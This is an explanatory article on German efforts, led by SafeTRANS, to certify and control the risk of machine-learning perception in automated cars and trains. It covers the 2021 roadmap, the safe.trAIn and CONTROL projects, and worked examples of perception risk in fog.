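In December 2021 a group of companies and researchers, with Damm as moderator, sent the federal research ministry a paper on a narrower problem, which was that safety engineers did not know how to certify components that rely on machine learning. The companies were Bosch, SAP, Siemens, Trumpf, Volkswagen and ZF, and Fränzle was among the researchers. SafeTRANS published a slightly modified version in 2023 as its *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications*.

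The group planned a Joint German Research Center that would bring specialists in AI and in formal methods together with industry. A "lighthouse project" would develop methods for applications that the companies selected. The group argued that no federal funding instrument allowed such close cooperation. It also warned that Germany would lose markets because of doubts about safety, and pointed to the car industry's "broad retreat" from highly autonomous driving. That description is now out of date, because driverless taxi fleets have since grown in China and the United States.

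The main obstacle to certification is that a learned component has no complete specification. An engineer can check a railway controller against the rule that two trains must never occupy the same section of track, but nobody can write a comparable rule for what a pedestrian looks like in every image. In supervised learning, the specification is implicit in the labels that people give to the training examples. If they label adults and children alike as "pedestrian", the car may predict that a child will look before following a ball into the road.

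Testing does not fill this gap. Testers normally divide inputs into classes and try a few from each, assuming that similar inputs lead to similar behaviour. This assumption often fails for neural networks, because a tiny change in an image can alter the result. Their confidence scores also tend to be too high for inputs unlike anything in their training data.

One response is certified robustness. For an image x and a classifier f, engineers prove that

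f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ₚ measures how much the image has changed, and ε is the largest change the proof covers. The guarantee is exact, but it may rule out errors from slight noise in the pixels without covering rain on the lens, which changes the image far more. The group criticised such measures as far from what real applications need, and noted that robust networks usually predict less accurately. It wanted researchers to concentrate on changes that are likely to occur in nature and dangerous.

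A second method is to make a network report how uncertain it is. The network may overestimate the probability of a hazard but must never underestimate it. A monitor compares each input with the training data, and if the two differ too much, the system moves to a safe state or hands the decision to a person. The group also recommended architectures in which a simpler component checks the learned component's decisions.

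Such a checker helps only if it does not fail together with the component it checks. Suppose, as an invented example, that each fails in one of 1,000 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, both fail in one of a million. If the checker fails in a tenth of the cases where the first component fails, both fail in one of 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. The group called the independence of AI components an open question, because they may have learned from observations of the system they are meant to back up.

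The group cited an estimate by Thompson and colleagues that the computing needed to train a network grows with at least the ninth power of the improvement in performance. Halving the error rate would then take at least 2⁹, or 512, times as much computing. The group therefore wanted to build physical laws and logical rules into networks so that they would not have to learn everything from examples.

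The environment may also change after approval. The group's example was electric scooters, which were absent from the streets in 2000 but common in 2020. A safety case is valid only for the operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed the system for. When those conditions change, the manufacturer must collect new data, retrain the network and renew the safety case.

Having people supervise the system creates a further difficulty. An explanation of a network's decision is useless if the operator cannot understand it in the available time. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The group proposed that the system contain a model of the operator's attention, knowledge and training, and use it to choose its explanations. But this model can also be wrong, so engineers would have to validate it. Some companies considered a safe handover to the driver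 so difficult that they thought they might as well build a car that needs no handover.

The group listed 47 research challenges and devised a scoring method to rank them. Companies rated their own problems from 1 to 10, and the group estimated how much each challenge would contribute to solving those problems. In the published example, on system safety, 43 of the 47 challenges have the same score, 9.40. System safety is a broad problem, and narrower ones may produce clearer differences, but a ministry could not have used this ranking, or the 2016 list, to choose projects.

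The research centre has no confirmed funding. SafeTRANS names no grant in the published paper, and its roadmapping page repeats the original wording that the partners "plan to launch" the centre.

### The railway as a test case

A separate project, safe.trAIn, did receive money from the federal economics ministry to prepare AI for a driverless regional train. It ran from 1 January 2022 to 31 March 2025, according to *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß. The SafeTRANS paper cannot have led to the project, because the group submitted it to a different ministry only weeks before the project began. Klein and Zeller explain in *safe.trAIn* that conventional automation alone cannot run driverless regional trains on open lines. Cornel Klein of Siemens also belonged to the industrial core team of the SafeTRANS proposal.

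The partners worked on criteria for developing and testing a system that detects obstacles on the track. The German standards institute DIN took part to bring the results into European and international standards. DIN describes safe.trAIn as the first official lighthouse project of the German AI standardisation roadmap. safe.trAIn is unrelated to the lighthouse project that SafeTRANS had planned.

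Regional and suburban lines still lacked an established technical substitute for a driver watching the track. DIN EN 50716:2024, a standard for railway software, explicitly advised against machine learning in safety-critical applications. A manufacturer seeking approval for a learned obstacle detector in 2025 could draw on the project's work, but would have had to argue against the standard.

Certification has got further for road vehicles, because the UN rules of June 2026 require a safety case for the driving system as a whole. A manufacturer can therefore surround a network with monitors and fallbacks and argue that the combination is safe, much as the 2021 group recommended. This makes it possible to approve a vehicle with a network trained beforehand, but it does not solve the harder problem of certifying a system that keeps learning in service.

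## The 2024 white paper on perception risk and the CONTROL project

A trained network in a vehicle may still misread the road, for example in fog, years after an authority has approved the vehicle. SafeTRANS took up this problem in its Closing the Gap Initiative, a group of experts from companies, universities and research institutes. The group's white paper is about controlling risk while automated cars and trains are in service.

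Benedikt, Böde and colleagues (2024) write in *Controlling Risk for Highly Automated Transportation Systems Operating in Complex Open Environments* that automated systems have shown their potential but still struggle to understand the "extremely complex open contexts" in which they may have to work. Nobody can list in advance all the situations that may arise in such surroundings. The group mainly aims to limit the risk from perception uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the vehicle's picture of its surroundings is correct and complete. The white paper has 114 pages, but DLR's repository makes the full text available only within DLR. The public abstract gives no details of the calculations, onboard monitoring or the vehicle's response.

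SafeTRANS already had this aim in 2016, when it hoped for "self-aware systems" that would reduce the risk from automated transport to an acceptable minimum. The 2016 working group also split the safety proof into behaviour and perception, and the white paper concentrates on perception.

DLR's record lists 58 authors in alphabetical order, among them Damm, Heidl, Fränzle and Niehaus, so no particular idea can be traced to Damm. Eight authors came from Kempten University of Applied Sciences, six each from Bosch and TU Braunschweig, and none from a carmaker. The 15 participating companies that SafeTRANS (2025) names include the inspection firms TÜV Nord and SGS but no carmaker. BMW and Daimler had joined the 2016 group. The absence of carmakers matters because a carmaker would have to sign the safety case for any car that used these methods.

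DLR dates the white paper by Benedikt and colleagues to February 2024, while the library of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology dates it to 2023 and also lists Jens Braband as an author. SafeTRANS presented it as a "New White Paper" on 3 June 2025, but that was probably not its first publication, because DLR's record from July 2024 already links to a SafeTRANS page about the initiative.

### Perception risk on a foggy road

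Engineers can estimate before launch how often a vehicle's perception will fail, but an average over all weather hides large differences between conditions. Suppose perception is inadequate in one hour of driving in a million. If 1% of hours are foggy and the rate in clear hours is 1 in 10 million, the rate in fog must be about 1 in 11,000. The foggy hours then account for 90% of the risk. A car that detects fog and drives more carefully in it can remove much of the danger without slowing down the rest of the time.

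The following example, which uses invented numbers and is not from the white paper, shows what this requires. A car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour in fog. Its radar indicates a stationary object 150 metres ahead, but its camera shows an empty road. The radar echo could come from a stopped car or a metal sign.

Before launch, the engineers measured how often each sensor makes mistakes. The radar detects 95% of stopped cars and gives a false echo on 1% of empty stretches of road. The camera misses 1% of stopped cars in clear weather and 80% in fog, and it practically never shows a car that isn't there. One stretch in 1,000 has a stopped car on it. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently and m is the camera's miss rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a stopped car when only the radar reports one:

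P(car | radar yes, camera no) = (0.001 × 0.95 × m) / (0.001 × 0.95 × m + 0.999 × 0.01).

The result is about 0.1% in clear weather and 7% in fog. The readings are the same in both cases, but in fog an empty camera image is little evidence that the road is empty. The car therefore has to monitor visibility as well as objects while driving.

At 7%, an emergency stop would be unnecessary 93 times out of 100 and might cause a collision from behind. Carrying on at full speed would be reckless. The car could instead slow down until it can stop within the distance d that its laser scanner still covers reliably:

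vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With half a second to react, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a reliable range of 30 metres, the highest safe speed is about 58 kilometres an hour. The car can slow to that speed by braking gently over about 100 metres. That leaves about 50 metres, enough for the scanner to give a reliable reading before the car has to stop.

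The assumption of independence is the weak point. Fog scatters laser light as well as blocking the camera's view, so the scanner's range may shrink just when the car relies on it. The 80% figure also holds only for fog similar to that measured. If the car underestimates how thick the fog is, it will use the wrong error rate and drive too fast.

Some researchers avoid probabilities and plan for the worst case. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a study unconnected with SafeTRANS, the starting point is a "perception contract" M, which limits how far the output of the sensors may differ from reality. For an output y, the set M⁻¹(y) contains every true state that the contract allows. R is the set of states that the system must never leave, and J(x) is a score for how risky a state x is. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the state

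x̂ = argmax J(x), for x in M⁻¹(y) ∩ R.

In the study's example of a car on a winding road, J is the distance from the centre of the lane. If the camera places the car 20 centimetres left of centre, with a possible error of 30 centimetres, the car could be anywhere from 50 centimetres left to 10 centimetres right. The controller therefore steers as if the car were 50 centimetres left. The researchers prove that this keeps the car within R as long as its real perception errors satisfy the contract.

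That condition is hard to guarantee in fog, and someone still has to establish the contract by measurement. The method also needs a single scale of risk to compare different dangers. If there may be a child in front of the car and a lorry close behind, braking hard makes the car less likely to hit the child but more likely to be hit by the lorry.

Whichever method engineers choose, a cautious monitor can raise false alarms that make the car less available. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor by the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost to false alarms. This scoring can give more weight to the more dangerous perception errors, whereas ordinary accuracy treats them all equally. The researchers tested the monitor only on the 87% of samples that lay within the conditions the system was designed for. They assumed that a separate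 device, which may matter most in thick fog, would detect when the car left those conditions.

Control of this kind already works in simpler settings. In a press release on idw, Fraunhofer researchers described machines that use a person's current task to estimate how likely that person is to step into the machine's path. They reported that the approach worked very well in warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. They were still adapting it to robotaxis and complex traffic, in a project due to end in June 2024. City streets are harder because, unlike in a warehouse, no operator knows who is there and what they are doing.

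### Whether technical measures are enough

In *Closing the gaps* (2023), which is not a SafeTRANS document, Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) and John McDermid of the University of York argue that automation in an open environment makes systems so complex that the safety proof itself becomes uncertain. They conclude that engineers cannot reach a tolerable level of remaining risk "through technical measures alone" and that staff, safety management, operating procedures and regulation all have to contribute.

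They support this with an analysis of fatal accidents. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Fraunhofer IKS (2022) cited the board's report in slides that sort such failures into three groups: poor decisions on deployment and weak regulation, unclear accountability in management, and mismatches between people, machines and their surroundings.

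A monitor of perception uncertainty could have helped in Tempe, since a classification that keeps changing is an obvious warning sign. It would not have made the driver watch the road or the company supervise its drivers better. In the fog example, people still have to decide whether the fleet should go out that morning and repeat the sensor measurements when a supplier changes the radar.

Burton also co-wrote the white paper, so he evidently thought technical control of perception risk was worth pursuing. He objects to relying on it alone. In their abstract, Benedikt and colleagues describe an approach to controlling risk that focuses mainly on perception, and they mention neither management nor regulation. The UN rules of 2026 come closer to what Burton and McDermid asked for, because they also cover the manufacturer's safety management.

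A limit on risk also needs a number, and people disagree about what it should measure. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), "safety" and "risk" have no precise meaning in everyday language, so companies, regulators and the public can agree that vehicles must be "safe" but mean different things by it. The review therefore calls for clear definitions in regulation.

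ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic failures in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people in a certain period, 10 of them cyclists. Automated cars in their place would kill 50 people, 20 of them cyclists. Total deaths would halve, but cyclist deaths would double, so a cyclist would have good grounds for calling the new risk unreasonable. Even if engineers calculated the risk perfectly, they might still not know whether to approve the cars.

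The white paper's title refers to controlling risk, a more modest aim than safety. The abstract does not specify an acceptable level of risk or who should choose it. The review's objection applies to any method whose result is a number, including the fog calculation above.

### The CONTROL project

In October 2025, 24 companies and research bodies began CONTROL, a project led by Siemens and the car parts supplier Valeo. It is due to run until September 2028. Fraunhofer IKS's *CONTROL* puts the total budget at 29 million euros. According to Ulm University's *More safety in difficult traffic situations*, the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy is paying 15.6 million of this.

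The partners want vehicles to cope with "long-tail" events, which Fraunhofer IKS describes as too rare to test economically but too frequent to ignore. For example, if there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation and each occurs once in 10 million kilometres, together they occur once in 10,000 kilometres. A test fleet that drives a million kilometres will meet about 100 of these events but only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. A catalogue based on those drives would omit the other 905. The vehicle therefore needs to react sensibly to situations its engineers have never seen.

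Several partners are working on different steps of this reaction. TU Braunschweig's *Greater safety for autonomous driving on roads and railways* (2025) describes research on detecting anomalies in sensor data during the drive. Ulm University, which receives 570,000 euros, is developing measures of data quality so that the vehicle can check whether its data are good enough to act on. TU Darmstadt is working on changing how the vehicle combines readings from several sensors (sensor fusion) while it is moving. In fog, for example, a car might give less weight to its camera and more to its radar.

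Fraunhofer IKS is developing an analysis tool that is meant to measure contradictions between camera, radar and laser scanner in real time and adjust the driving accordingly, for example by reducing speed or steering around an obstacle. According to the institute, existing methods consider only clearly identifiable faults, such as a broken camera. But a working camera can also give a misleading picture in fog.

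The partners also want one safety argument for both road and rail that covers uncertainty from the sensors to the driving decision. TU Braunschweig is contributing to this argument and to a method for testing a vehicle's behaviour in defined scenarios. The partners plan to try out the results in simulation, on test benches and in test vehicles.

A train cannot steer around a branch on the track, and it needs a long distance to stop. With a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of one second, a train at 120 kilometres an hour needs about 730 metres. If its sensors can detect obstacles only up to 100 metres away in fog, it would have to slow to about 43 kilometres an hour to stop in time. Human drivers normally keep to the line speed in fog, because signals keep the trains apart and nobody expects a driver to stop for every obstacle. A driverless train that could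 always stop within its detection range would be safer than today's trains but far too slow for the timetable. Better sensors can ease the choice, but the partners will still have to decide whether the added safety or the timetable matters more.

CONTROL has been running for just over a year. The partners' announcements describe what they intend to build but contain no test results, so it is too early to tell whether the methods work in the situations they are meant for.

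### The link between the paper and the project

Fraunhofer IKS gives the project's full name as "Controlling Risk for Highly Automated Transportation Systems Operating in Complex Open Environments", which matches the white paper's title. The match is almost certainly deliberate, since the paper covers the same subject and came out well before the project began. Cornel Klein of Siemens, one of the project's two leaders, co-wrote the paper. Other authors came from Fraunhofer IKS and the universities of Braunschweig, Darmstadt and Ilmenau, all now partners in CONTROL.

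TU Darmstadt's *BMWE Control started* (2025) gives a different account of CONTROL's origin. It says that the automated driving flagship initiative of the VDA, the car industry association, "initiated and developed" the project in a tradition that began with PEGASUS. TU Darmstadt had two authors on the white paper, so the university knew of SafeTRANS's work when it credited the VDA.

The VDA's initiative had the means to organise CONTROL. VDA describes it as a way for German carmakers and suppliers to develop technology together against competitors with more capital. Bosch's *German industry proposes new development standard for safe automated driving* credits the initiative with starting an earlier project, VVM, a successor to PEGASUS that the economics ministry also funded. The VDA's role would also explain why CONTROL includes vehicle manufacturers when the white paper had none among its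 authors. Valeo and Ulm University are also missing from the lists of people and institutions behind the paper.

SafeTRANS does not claim credit for CONTROL. Its roadmap page advertises "Initiating Roadmaps and Projects" and lists the white paper, but does not mention the project. An association that relies partly on project work would have good reason to publicize such a success. The announcements by Fraunhofer IKS, Ulm University and TU Braunschweig do not mention the white paper.

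The two accounts are compatible. Klein and other authors may have brought the title and the research problem from SafeTRANS to the VDA, which then helped to assemble the partners and submit the proposal to the ministry. This is an inference from the title, the dates and the people, since neither SafeTRANS nor the project partners describe such a handover. The case for SafeTRANS's influence is still stronger here than for PEGASUS, which had already started when the 2016 roadmap appeared. But the ministry had funded two earlier projects in the same line, and it might well have funded a third on rare situations without the SafeTRANS paper.
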